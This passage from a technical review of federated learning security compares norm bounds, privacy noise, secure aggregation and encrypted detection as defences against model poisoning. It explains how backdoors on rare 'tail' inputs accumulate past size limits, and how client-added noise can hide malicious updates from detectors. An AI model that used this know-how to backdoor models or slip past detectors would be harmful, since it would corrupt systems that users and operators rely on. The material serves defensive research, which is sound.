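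Ma and colleagues doubt this claim. The usual proof that masking is secure against a malicious server relies on a hypothetical experiment in which some of the random values behind the masks change after the server has seen the messages. Commitments prevent such changes, so this proof no longer works once clients have to prove things about their masked updates. Ma and colleagues point out that RoFL came without a formal proof of security against a malicious server. They do not describe an attack, and they accept that a protocol with this security may be possible. Until someone proves that RoFL has it, an operator should probably treat RoFL's privacy as established only against an honest-but-curious server.

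Two or more servers that do not collude could check updates much more efficiently. However, people in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that organisations had struggled to set this up, even with an outside non-profit running one of the servers. RoFL and the later protocols compared below therefore rely on a single server.

### What bounds stopped in RoFL's tests

Lycklama and colleagues tested bounds on update size in two image tasks, starting from partly trained models. They tried three kinds of attack designed with the bound in mind. For each task, they chose one backdoor for inputs common in honest clients' data and one for a *tail target*, meaning inputs rare in that data.

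| | Handwritten digits | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients per round | 30 of 3,383 | 40 of 100 |
| Common target | Ordinary sevens read as ones | Green cars labelled as birds |
| Tail target | Sevens with a crossbar read as ones | One airline's planes labelled as trucks |
| Common target: little success with | Up to 6.6% malicious clients per round | Up to 5% |
| Common target: over 50% success with | 26.7% malicious clients per round | 50% |
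| Tail target: rounds until 50% success, with one malicious client in every round | 75 | 500 |

Without a limit on update length, a single client could plant a backdoor in one round. A limit of 4 on the digits and 5 on the photographs stopped every one-round attack on the common targets. One-round attacks on tail targets also failed under a tighter limit of 1.5 times the median length.

An attacker that took part in every round was harder to stop. Without a bound on update size, the common backdoors worked more than 95% of the time on the digits and more than 80% on the photographs. With a suitable bound, they worked less than 10% of the time on both, and the models lost hardly any accuracy on their main tasks.

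As the number of malicious clients grew, the common backdoors began to work despite the bound. By then, sending manipulated updates gave the attacker only a modest advantage over training normally on poisoned data. Limiting this advantage may be the most useful effect of a bound. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who could only poison data needed far more clients than one who controlled the updates, and a bound pushes attackers towards needing that larger number.

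Tight bounds also worked well against attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy, which lowered it by less than 6 percentage points.

Tail targets were the exception, where the backdoor took many rounds to establish but the bound did not prevent it. The attacker does not need naturally rare inputs. When Lycklama and colleagues added an artificial pattern to common images, these also behaved like tail targets, and the backdoor's success rose by more than 85% on the digits and 25% on the photographs.

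### Why rare inputs stay exposed

When an attacker trains the model to label ordinary sevens as ones, updates from nearly every honest client counteract the change, because those clients' own data contain correctly labelled sevens. If the attacker instead uses sevens with a crossbar and no honest client in the round has any, no honest update counteracts the change. The attacker's small changes then accumulate in the model from round to round.

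Suppose the bound lets the attacker move the model 0.01 towards the backdoor in every round, and honest training then removes a fixed fraction of the total shift. If honest clients remove half of it, the shift never exceeds 0.02. If they remove only a thousandth, it reaches about 0.95 after 100 rounds. Real training is less regular than this, but Lycklama and colleagues saw the same contrast when the attacker took part in just one round and there was no bound. The common backdoor almost disappeared within a few rounds, while the tail backdoor on the digits lasted at least 200.

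If an operator stops the model from learning rare examples, the model will also serve unusual users worse. A person who writes sevens with a crossbar contributes a few examples unlike anyone else's. The model has to memorise these to classify them correctly, and it memorises wrongly labelled examples by the same process. In one test, a model learned to recognise images of random noise in fewer than 100 rounds. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that no norm bound can stop a persistent attack on tail targets without also preventing the model from learning about unrepresentative data. They suggest that limiting memorisation, for instance with privacy noise, might help, but this would also affect honest people with rare data.

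How much this matters depends on whether an attacker can take part often enough. Lycklama and colleagues think that is unlikely in large phone systems, because the server selects clients at random from a huge population. To average one client per round of 30, an attacker would need about 3.3% of all clients, or 330,000 phones out of 10 million. Wang and colleagues' finding suggests that 0.5% might be enough, which would still be 50,000 phones.

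Hospitals are in a worse position because, in a group of ten, one compromised hospital supplies 10% of the updates in every round. That is above the 6.6% at which the bound still held for ordinary digits, and a rare tumour could well be a tail target. A bound would still help, because it prevents one member from taking over the model in a single round, but the hospitals would need other defences against an attacker who works over many rounds.

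### Later protocols

RoFL's main practical weakness is that a cheating client can force the server to abandon a round. Ma and colleagues compare it with three other systems that check hidden updates: EIFFeL, ACORN and Armadillo. EIFFeL (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) allows any check that can be written as a computation. ACORN (Bell and colleagues, 2023) comes as *ACORN-detect*, which stops when it detects cheating, and *ACORN-robust*, which identifies the cheating client and removes its input. Armadillo is Ma and colleagues' own system, so their comparison may favour it.

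In the table, n is the number of clients in a round, ℓ is the number of entries in an update, and C is the size of a committee that helps with decryption. A round means one exchange of messages between the server and the clients, and a single round of training takes several of these exchanges.

| System | What clients can prove | Message rounds | Growth of a client's work | Finishes despite cheats | Conditions for privacy |
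|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Any chosen check | 4 | ℓ × n² | Yes | Needs a public bulletin board |
| RoFL | L2 or L∞ bound | 6 | ℓ × log n | No | Claims to withstand a malicious server, without a formal proof |
| ACORN-detect | L2 or L∞ bound | 7 | ℓ × log n | No | Same as RoFL |
| ACORN-robust | L2 or L∞ bound | 9–13 for 1,000 clients | ℓ × log n + log² n | Yes | Honest-but-curious server |
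| Armadillo | L2 or L∞ bound | 3 | ℓ + C | Yes | Honest-but-curious server |

EIFFeL is the most flexible but becomes impractical in large groups, because going from 100 clients to 1,000 would multiply each client's work by 100. EIFFeL might suit a group of ten hospitals, which could use it for more complex checks than a size limit.

The number of message rounds matters because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one. A protocol that tolerates 15% dropouts will fail if it has 20 rounds and loses 1% of the clients in each. The server could lose fewer clients by waiting longer, but that slows every round. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, Armadillo computed a sum up to 8.9 times as fast as ACORN-robust, although its clients did about 1.6 times as much computation. The ACORN-robust figures are estimates because its designers never implemented it.

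In Armadillo, each client encrypts its update with a fresh key and splits the key among a committee of 512 clients. The committee members add up the shares they hold, so the server can rebuild the sum of the keys and decrypt only the sum of the updates. Clients prove that they encrypted and shared everything correctly and that their updates are within the size limit. If a committee member receives a bad share, it can prove this to the server, which removes the cheating client and finishes the sum.

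The server must be honest-but-curious partly because a malicious one could use this complaint procedure to trick honest committee members into revealing their shares of an honest client's key. Committee members also use the same keys for many rounds, so someone who later broke into enough of their devices and obtained the server's old records could decrypt past updates. This would undermine one of the main benefits of hiding updates, that a later breach reveals only sums. Committee members can prevent this by replacing their keys regularly and erasing the old ones.

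For an update with 1,000 entries, Armadillo's client needed about 1 second of computing on a laptop chip to make its proofs, and it uploaded 166 kB. For 16,000 entries, it needed about 15 seconds and uploaded 660 kB. Models of these sizes are very small, and even the smallest one that Lycklama and colleagues trained was larger. Ma and colleagues assumed that at most 5% of clients were malicious and at most 5% dropped out.

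Researchers are still working on this problem. Joo, Hong and Shin (2026) write in *TIERSECAGG* that a single design rarely combines privacy, tolerance of dropouts and resistance to corrupted inputs.

### The cost for larger models

Lycklama and colleagues trained four small models with 48 clients and compared secure aggregation alone with two versions of RoFL. The table gives the seconds of computation per training round.

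| Model | Parameters | No proofs | L2 bound, every entry checked | L∞ bound, random sample checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 20 |
| Photographs, small | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 38 |
| Photographs, large | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 131 |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | 1,114 |

The L2 figures for the two largest models are extrapolations. Proofs add proportionally less time to the Shakespeare model because its ordinary training is already slow. With sampling, the proofs increase its total training time by about a quarter. The rounding reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

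Compressing the updates makes the L2 version faster. For the larger photograph model, Lycklama and colleagues cut the number of values each client sent from 273,000 to 40,000. The time per round fell from about 2,250 seconds to 208, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%. The server can also start the next training round while still checking the last one, and go back if a proof is invalid. This made training 39% faster on the larger photograph model and 18% faster on the Shakespeare text.

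Language models have far more than the 262,000 parameters used in RoFL's measurements. The resources its proofs require grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so those measurements give a rough idea of what larger models would need. In the next table, only the first row contains measurements, and the other rows are estimates. All figures are for one client in one training round, with an L2 bound. The lower times are for a powerful machine and the higher ones for a weak one.

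| Parameters in the update | Time to make the proofs | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 3–9 minutes | 75 MB |
| 4.2 million | 42 minutes to 2.3 hours | 1.2 GB |
| 160 million | 27 hours to 3.6 days | 46 GB |
| 8 billion | 55 days to 6 months | 2.3 TB |

Proofs for all 8 billion parameters are impractical. Sampling would not solve the problem, because clients would still have to send a commitment for every entry. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from Armadillo's scope because they consider federated training of such models generally impractical.

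That reason is less convincing if clients train only small *adapters*. In the method known as LoRA, which Zhu and colleagues used in some of their federated experiments, a large weight matrix W stays fixed, and clients train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a thickness of 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. A model with 64 such pairs would have about 4.2 million trainable parameters, as in the second row of the table. Each client would need an hour or two of computing and a 1.2 GB upload per round, which hospitals could manage but phones could not. The server would need about five minutes to check each client's proofs, and it could spread that work over several machines.

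But adapters make the bound harder to interpret. Limiting the changes to B and A does not directly limit the change to their product, which is what affects the model. Suppose B and A are single numbers. Raising both by 1 increases their product by 6 if they start at 2 and 3, but by 51 if they start at 20 and 30. The server knows the current B and A, so it could adjust the bound accordingly, but the bounds that worked for small image models are little help in deciding how.

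Training only adapters does not remove the need to hide updates. Zhu and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can recover text from adapter updates too.

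## Whether privacy noise also weakens backdoors

A norm bound limits what an attacker can do in one round, but small changes aimed at rare inputs can add up over hundreds of rounds. Differential privacy combines a norm bound with random noise, and its privacy budget covers all of training. If no single client can change the final model much, an attacker who controls one client should have little effect on it, whichever inputs they target.

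Unlike a detector, privacy noise does not require the server to recognise an attack. But like a norm bound, it also limits the influence of honest clients with unusual data. If fifty dialect speakers are enough to overcome the noise, the same number of attackers may be able to plant a backdoor.

### From one attacker to several

Suppose a model trained only by honest clients would make the attacker's chosen mistake 1% of the time. If the attacker then takes over one client, a privacy budget of ε limits that rate to e^ε times 1%, plus the small allowance δ. At ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7%.

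If the attacker takes over a second client, the same argument applies again, starting from 2.7%. Every further client multiplies the limit by e^ε, so for k clients:

rate with k attackers ≤ e^(kε) × rate without them + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This extension of differential privacy is called *group privacy*. The table shows the multiplier e^(kε) for several budgets.

| Budget ε | 1 attacker | 3 attackers | 10 attackers |
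|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 8,100 | Over 10 trillion |
| 8 | Almost 3,000 | Over 26 billion | Astronomical |

With a starting rate of 1%, a multiplier of 20 still limits the mistake to about 20% of cases. A multiplier of 100 or more provides no guarantee, because no rate can exceed 100%. The guarantee is useful only while k × ε is below about 4.6, so it covers at most four attackers at ε = 1, one at ε = 3 and none at ε = 8. It covers more attackers if the starting rate is lower, but an operator who does not know the attacker's target cannot measure that rate.

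Google has trained more than thirty language models for its keyboard with the server adding noise. The lowest privacy budget that Daly and colleagues report for these models is 0.994. At that budget, three hostile phones could multiply the rate of a mistake by 20, and eight could multiply it by about 2,800. Eight clients were enough for a fairly successful backdoor in the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. At the highest budget, 13.69, a single phone could multiply the rate by about 880,000.

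These budgets may be reasonable for privacy, which concerns what one person's data reveals, but they guarantee almost no protection against an attacker with a few dozen phones. The formula describes the worst case, so the noise may still weaken a real attack, but an operator would need experiments to show that it does.

### Who adds the noise

The argument assumes that the attacker can neither exceed the norm bound nor remove the noise. This assumption holds if the server clips every update and adds noise to the sum, because the server does both regardless of what the attacker sends.

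A server that receives only masked updates can also add noise to their sum. It can't clip the updates, but it could require the zero-knowledge proofs of length described in the previous section. Together, the proofs and noise would provide the group privacy guarantee without showing the server any individual update. Clients would still have to trust the server to add the noise.

If clients add the noise themselves, a malicious client can leave it out. Under distributed differential privacy, the honest clients' noise remains in the sum. If 50 of 1,000 clients add no noise, the standard deviation of the total noise falls by only about 2.5%. The greater danger is that a malicious client also ignores the norm bound.

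Proving the length of an update is harder once the client has added noise to it. Suppose the norm bound is 1, the noise in each entry of the sum should have a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 clients share the work. Each client then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 to every entry. Over a million entries, that noise has a length of about 32. A limit on the noisy update would have to be at least that high, which would let an attacker send a malicious update about 32 times the intended length. The client would instead have to prove that its original update was within the bound and that the noise it added was really random.

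### Protecting a record or a client

Record-level privacy offers little protection against an attacker who controls a whole client, because the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows, as it did for the person with 500 messages. Even the weakened guarantee assumes that the client follows the training procedure, which an attacker who writes its own update can ignore.

Record-level privacy can help against a weaker attacker. Suppose someone slips three mislabelled scans into the data of an honest hospital, which then trains with the required clipping and noise. Here k is three records, so the multiplier is 20 at ε = 1. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for both levels, but its record-level guarantee assumes that even malicious participants follow the training procedure and corrupt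 only their data.

Only client-level privacy limits an attacker who controls a whole client. Large phone systems can use it. Small groups of hospitals are likely to choose record-level privacy because it needs less noise, but record-level privacy does not protect them from a hostile member.

### Early experiments with noise

The main early experiments used small models, and their results were encouraging. The largest set of handwritten-digit tests in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* used 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server selected 24 clients per round for 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was always an attacker. The attacker wanted the model to classify any digit as a zero if one corner pixel was white.

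| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm bound of 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Norm bound of 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Norm bound of 5 and slight noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Noise added by clients, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Noise added by clients, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Noise added by the server, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Noise added by the server, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

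Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm bounds. Their digit results support this only for the looser bound of 5. The bound of 3 reduced the backdoor's success to 7%, almost as low as the best result with noise, with far less loss of accuracy. The privacy budgets for the two kinds of noise are also not comparable, because the clients' noise protected single records while the server's noise protected whole clients.

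On the CIFAR-10 photographs, noise had a clearer advantage. A norm bound of 10 reduced the backdoor's success from 90% to 26%, while server noise at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. A tighter bound might have done as well, but the tests on photographs included only one bound.

The results on text were worse. For three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, server noise at ε = 1.2 left success rates of 39–50%, compared with 78–83% without a defence. On tweets, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 55%. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, because the model only had to decide whether a tweet was positive or negative.

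Naseri and colleagues also tested attackers who leave out their own noise. With client-added noise, the backdoor worked better in this case than with no defence. They explain that noise restricts how honest clients can train, so an attacker who leaves it out can have more influence on the average. An operator who asks clients to add noise but cannot check that they do may therefore make a backdoor more effective.

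Noise protected privacy better than a norm bound did. In a membership inference test with four participants, the attacker was right 75% of the time without a defence, 74% with a norm bound and 52% with server noise, where guessing would give 50%. The noise reduced the model's accuracy from 82% to 69%. An operator who needs this privacy protection may also gain some resistance to backdoors, but these results are a weak reason to add noise for that resistance alone.

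### How many attackers a proof can cover

Xie and colleagues turned the group privacy argument into a *certificate*, a proof that a given number of attackers cannot change the model's answer to a particular input. The certificate holds against any attack strategy, known or unknown.

It compares the model's average confidence in its preferred answer with its average confidence in the runner-up. With k attackers, confidence in the preferred answer can fall by a factor of e^(kε), and confidence in the runner-up can rise by the same factor. Ignoring δ, the answer is safe if:

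confidence in preferred answer / confidence in runner-up > e^(2kε)

Suppose the model gives its two leading answers 99% and 1%, a ratio of 99. At ε = 1, two attackers can reduce the ratio by a factor of at most 55, so they cannot change the top answer. Three could reduce it by a factor of up to 403, so the certificate covers only two. At ε = 8, the certificate does not cover even one attacker, because the ratio would have to exceed 8 million.

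Adding more noise doesn't always help. Suppose the noise needed for ε = 0.1 leaves the model with 52% confidence in one answer and 48% in the other. The ratio between them is 1.08, and a single attacker could reduce it by a factor of 1.22, which is enough to change the answer. The best privacy budget is small enough to limit the attackers' influence but large enough to leave the model reasonably sure of its answers.

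In the experiments, 200 clients trained a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With the best budget, about 0.63, the model was 97% accurate. The certificates covered at most about four attackers, or 2% of the clients, and only for some of the test images. The best budgets were smaller for telling aeroplanes from birds (about 0.15) and for judging tweets (about 0.22). All three budgets are below the lowest that Daly and colleagues report for Google's keyboard. When clients' data differed more, the certificates covered fewer attackers.

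These numbers describe the average answer of many models, so Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to estimate it. They acknowledge that each model uses up privacy budget. Simply adding the budgets of 1,000 models at ε = 0.63 gives a total of ε = 630, which provides no meaningful privacy. Training a single model would keep ε at 0.63 but give a much less reliable estimate of the average. The experiments show how the proof works, but an operator could not use the same procedure to get both a certificate and strong privacy.

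The reported certificates also concern ordinary test images. The theory covers images with a backdoor trigger too, but only if an honestly trained model would classify them confidently, which an operator cannot check without knowing the trigger.

### Why noise interferes with robust aggregation

An operator could have clients add noise to their updates and have the server use robust aggregation on the noisy updates, rather than relying on noise alone. This seems to offer both privacy and inspection, since the server would see every update, but only with noise added.

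Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* that privacy noise and robust aggregation do not combine easily. Robust aggregation needs honest updates to be fairly similar, and noise makes them differ more. The problem gets worse as models grow, because privacy requires adding noise to every entry of an update.

Suppose each client computes a gradient from a batch of 100 examples, and no example's gradient is longer than 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for a single training step, their formula gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.1 for each entry of the gradient. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 100, while an honest client's gradient has a length of at most 1.

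If two honest gradients of length 1 point in the same direction, their cosine similarity is 1. After each client adds its noise, the similarity averages about 0.0001 and varies by chance by about 0.001, so a detector comparing directions would measure almost nothing but noise. Averaging many clients' updates would cancel much of the noise, but the detector has to decide which updates to discard before they are averaged.

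Larger batches reduce the noise because each example has less influence on the gradient. In this example, a batch of 10,000 would bring the noise's length down to about 1. The batch must grow with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large needs batches ten times as large. Otherwise, the share of attackers that the method is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks. Ignoring constant factors, with a batch of 100 the method would tolerate about 9% attackers for a model with a million parameters and 1% for one with 100 million.

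Guerraoui and colleagues concluded that providing both guarantees was impractical for large models. However, they relied on a condition that is sufficient for robust aggregation to work but may not be necessary. Later work used a weaker condition and reached a less pessimistic conclusion.

### The price of having both

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, calculated how much error is unavoidable when a system must protect clients' records from a curious server and also tolerate malicious clients. They consider n clients with m records each, of which f are malicious, and a model with d parameters. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the error is at least:

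d / (ε² × n × m²) + (f / n) × 1 / (ε² × m²) + (f / n) × G²

The first term is the penalty due to privacy alone. It grows with model size and shrinks as more clients join or clients contribute more records. Halving ε quadruples it.

The last term is due to malicious clients alone. G measures how much honest clients' data differ, so the term is largest when there are many attackers and the honest clients' data differ widely. Collecting more records per client does not remove it.

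The middle term is the extra loss of accuracy from requiring privacy and robustness together. It is f/d times the first term, so it is usually tiny for a large model. With three malicious hospitals out of ten (f = 3) and a million parameters (d = 1,000,000), it is three millionths of the loss from privacy alone. There is therefore a three-way conflict between privacy, robustness and accuracy, but most of the loss of accuracy comes from the privacy noise itself.

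This favourable result depends on how the server combines the updates. Allouah and colleagues propose a rule called SMEA, which controls the spread, in any direction, of the updates it averages. With older rules such as medians, their analysis gives a middle term d times as large. With three malicious hospitals, that term would be three times the error from privacy alone. SMEA also needs access to each noisy update separately, so an operator cannot simply run it under secure aggregation.

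Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work in which privacy and robustness helped each other when the server could be trusted with the unprotected data. Privacy and robustness conflict when clients must protect their data from the server, because each client then has to add enough noise to hide its own records. This fits the difference between adding noise to the sum of the updates and adding it to every update.

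The formula does not show how well such a system resists backdoors. It measures the average error on honest clients' data, and a backdoor aimed at rare inputs may hardly change that average. In addition, the proof that SMEA achieves nearly the lowest possible error is for a simpler class of training problems than neural networks.

### When noise hides an attack

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted for the IEEE S&P 2027 security conference, found that noise added by clients can hide malicious updates from existing detectors. The average attack success rate against six defences was 90.3%.

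This is strong evidence against treating client-added noise and a detector as independent protections. Adding noise to a system that relies on inspection may weaken the inspection, and detection rates measured without noise no longer apply.

The finding is consistent with the group privacy argument, because it concerns noise that clients add to protect single records, and that noise does not limit the influence of an attacker who controls whole clients. A client-level guarantee, with an enforced norm bound and noise added to the sum, would still hold against the same attack. But it would be useful only with a small privacy budget and very few attackers, and the finding is not evidence that the larger budgets used in practice are safe.

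A system can use both noise and detection if it inspects the updates before adding any noise. *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, describes a way to do this with two servers. Each client splits its update into secret shares, one for each server. The servers jointly filter out unusual updates and add up the rest without learning which ones they discarded. Each server then adds its own noise to the sum. A program inside trusted hardware could also filter and sum the updates before adding noise.

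Filtering updates before adding noise keeps the noise from interfering with detection, but it complicates the privacy calculation. One client's update can affect which other updates the filter discards, so its influence on the sum may exceed its own length. The noise has to be large enough to cover this indirect influence too. *FLiPD* also requires that its two servers not collude, since together they could reconstruct every client's update.

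## Running detection on masked or encrypted updates

A size limit applies to each update separately, so in the earlier table of five clients it could not show that E's update pointed away from the other four. Detecting that requires comparing the updates with one another or with a trusted reference, but the server can learn the result without reading the updates. Designers have tried revealing the sums of small groups of updates, running a detector under cryptography, and testing each update on other clients' private data.

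### How large a group should be

Under ordinary secure aggregation, the server receives one sum for the whole round. If the clients form small groups and the server receives a sum for each, it can drop the groups whose sums look wrong. Each member's update stays hidden within the group's sum, but when the server drops a group because of an attacker, it also discards the honest members' updates.

If 5% of clients are malicious and the groups are random, a group of g clients contains no attacker with probability 0.95^g. The last column shows how much of the honest clients' work the server discards if it drops exactly the groups that contain an attacker.

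| Clients per group | Chance that all are honest | Honest updates lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 37% |
| 20 | 36% | 62% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

Groups of two waste little honest work but give hardly any privacy, because a member who learns the sum can subtract its own update to get its partner's. In some tests, Shrikanth and colleagues recovered most of the sentences even from sums over four clients. Groups of 20 protect their members better, but the server would lose most of the honest work.

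Large groups also make an attacker harder to spot. If honest updates vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the group's size, while one attacker's contribution stays the same. In a group of 20, an attack therefore stands out about 4.5 times less than in a single update.

### Showing only the leading digits

*SAFELearning* uses fairly large groups and reveals only part of each group's sum. The server and the clients jointly generate the grouping at random, so neither can place a particular client in a particular group. Clients don't learn who else is in their group, which makes it hard for attackers to spread themselves evenly across groups and make all the sums look alike.

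Each client adds two layers of masks. One layer cancels within the client's group. The other cancels only when the server adds all the groups together, but it covers only the lower digits of each number, so the server can read the leading digits of every group's sum.

Suppose the masks cover the last three digits, a group has 37 members, and each honest client's value for some parameter lies between −5 and 5. If all the members are honest, their values add up to between −185 and 185, so the server sees a 0 in the thousands place. If one member sends 3,000 instead, the sum lies between 2,820 and 3,180, and the server sees a 2 or a 3 where the other groups show a 0.

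The server measures how far each group's visible digits are from the current model. If the distances vary much more than in recent rounds, it replaces the farthest group's contribution with the current model and repeats the check.

The tests used real backdoors, including the one that labels green cars as birds. They trained ResNet-18, a model with about 11 million parameters, with 1,000 simulated clients divided into 27 groups. When the attackers acted near the end of training, the server detected every attack in most tests, with no false alarms, and the backdoor failed. When attackers outnumbered groups, the server rejected nearly everything and training stalled. With 50 attackers among the 1,000 clients, only about four of the 27 groups would be free of them.

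These results depend on the assumption that attackers must enlarge their updates considerably, even if they attack over several rounds. Lycklama and colleagues later found that many small changes could implant backdoors for rare inputs, even under a tight size limit. Such changes might never show up in the digits the server can see.

The privacy argument also has limits. The designers choose the number of visible digits so that an upper bound on what a group's sum reveals matches the bound for the full sum of all clients, but the actual leaks could still differ. The argument assumes that the server is honest-but-curious and colludes with only a limited share of any group.

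### Overlapping groups

A server that drops a whole group does not identify which member was responsible. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts a solution from medical testing, where laboratories save effort by testing mixed samples from several people. If each person's sample goes into a different combination of mixtures, the pattern of positive results indicates who is infected.

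In their small example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. Suppose the tests never make mistakes. If only the first group tests positive, clients 2, 3 and 5 are innocent, and clients 1 and 4 are suspects. If both groups test positive, client 2 alone could explain both results. With 5% of clients malicious, the probability that client 2 is an attacker is then about 85%. In the other 15% of cases, client 2 is honest and each group contains another attacker.

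Overlapping groups can reveal a client's update if they are badly chosen. In the earlier example with updates of 4, −1 and 10, a server that knew the sum for A, B and C (13) and the sum for B and C (9) could subtract the second from the first to get A's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection depends on the smallest number of clients whose updates remain in any combination of the group sums. In their five-client example that number is three, so each client is as well protected as in a secure sum of three clients' updates.

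The server tests each group by measuring the accuracy of the group's combined model on a small validation set and comparing the group models with one another. It then clusters the groups and treats the cluster with the highest accuracy as clean. If every group contains an attacker, the server has no clean group to use for comparison.

The server tested groups in only one round of each experiment, which limited the extra communication to that round. With 15 clients and a photograph classifier, the method identified malicious clients with few errors and made the attack much less successful. But these attackers only mislabelled their training data. Flipping the labels of an ordinary class affects many validation images, while a backdoor may affect none, so the results do not show that the test would find a backdoor.

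FedGT is meant for institutions, and its groups would have to be small. In a consortium of ten hospitals, the server might see the summed updates of three or four. The hospitals could accept this only after checking how much such sums reveal about their patients.

### Comparing vectors that nobody can read

Cryptographic methods can compute a detector's result directly from the hidden updates, without using group sums. Many detectors use cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries.

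Suppose two servers want to compare E's update, (4, −3), with a reference of (4, 4) that both know. E splits its update into two random-looking shares, (9, 2) and (−5, −5), and sends one to each server. The first server calculates 9 × 4 + 2 × 4 = 44, and the second calculates −5 × 4 − 5 × 4 = −40. These add up to 4, the correct dot product. Dividing by the lengths of the update and the reference gives 0.14, as in the earlier table, and neither server has seen E's update.

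Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, because neither server holds enough information to do its part alone. A standard solution uses random numbers a and b and their product c, which the servers hold only as shares prepared in advance. To multiply hidden numbers x and y, the servers reveal x − a and y − b, then use:

x × y = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b)

If x is 3, y is 4, a is 7 and b is −2, the servers reveal −4 and 6. Someone who doesn't know a and b can learn nothing about x and y from these numbers. The formula gives −14 + 8 + 42 − 24 = 12. In practice, the servers calculate shares of the 12 and keep it hidden until they have finished the whole comparison.

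Each multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages. Comparing every pair of updates from 100 clients, with 100,000 parameters per update, takes about 495 million multiplications. Sorting and clustering add work because the servers also have to compare hidden numbers.

A server could instead run the detector alone using fully homomorphic encryption. However, *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption limited to one operation, such as addition, is often at least 85 times as efficient. Two servers avoid much of this extra computation because they can use ordinary arithmetic on their shares. They also have fast, permanent connections, so a phone can send its shares and disconnect.

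### What two servers can do

*FLAME* (2021) describes a two-server version of its detector that performs the usual steps on shares of the model updates. In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10 photographs, this version rejected every poisoned model. The ordinary version accepted a few, but the backdoor still failed.

Hiding the updates did not make the detector worse, but it cannot fix the weaknesses FLAME showed in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues.

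The two-server version was up to about a thousand times slower than the ordinary one. For a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, the servers needed about six hours per round with 100 clients. At that rate, 500 rounds would take more than four months. The two test machines had a very fast local connection, and servers run by independent organisations would probably have a slower one. According to *FLAIRS* (2023), the cosine comparisons are computationally intensive even without encryption.

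ELSA (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) also uses two servers, but for a simpler check. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes it as limited to checking conditions such as a maximum update length. ELSA therefore probably shares the strengths and weaknesses of size limits. It allows for malicious servers, whereas most two-server systems assume honest-but-curious ones.

Chandran and colleagues compared ELSA's traffic in one round with that of their own FLiPD and of FLOD, an earlier two-server design that compares each update with a model kept by the servers.

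| System | Upload per client, 100,000 parameters | Upload per client, 500,000 parameters | Reported traffic between servers, 100 clients with 100,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 51.6 MB | 258 MB | 9.0 GB |
| FLOD | 0.8 MB | 4 MB | 4.5 GB |
| FLiPD | 0.4 MB | 2 MB | 7.0 GB |

A FLiPD client uploads only slightly more data than it would without protection. It sends one server a short random seed, which the server expands into a full-length share, and the other server a second share the same size as the update.

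The traffic between servers may be much higher than the table suggests. Chandran and colleagues say that FLiPD's filtering traffic grows with the square of the number of clients, but the figures they report only double between 50 and 100 clients. In one passage they describe these figures as traffic *per client*, which would explain the mismatch and bring the total for 100 clients to about 700 GB.

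FLiPD's filter counts how many bits differ between each update and all the others. It rejects any update whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Chandran and colleagues call the attacks they tested backdoors, but report only the model's accuracy, so the tests don't measure hidden behaviour. They tested two small models, a linear classifier for physical activities and a network for handwritten digits.

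Even measured by accuracy, FLiPD performed poorly. With 20% of clients malicious, it beat plain averaging in only two of eight comparisons. When attackers flipped the labels of handwritten digits, it reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for plain averaging and 83.6% for FLAME.

The threshold may be part of the problem. Suppose 20% of clients are attackers who share one total, and all the honest clients share a lower one. The attackers are then exactly two standard deviations above the mean, so the filter keeps them. Differences among the honest clients would increase the standard deviation and put the attackers below the limit.

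All these systems need at least one server that does not collude with the others. Chandran and colleagues expect laws, contracts and concern for reputation to prevent collusion. For that to be realistic, two companies running the servers would need separate staff, owners and computer systems, since one intruder or one court order might otherwise reach both halves of the data. People in the industry told Lycklama and colleagues that such arrangements have been hard to set up.

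### Doing it with one server

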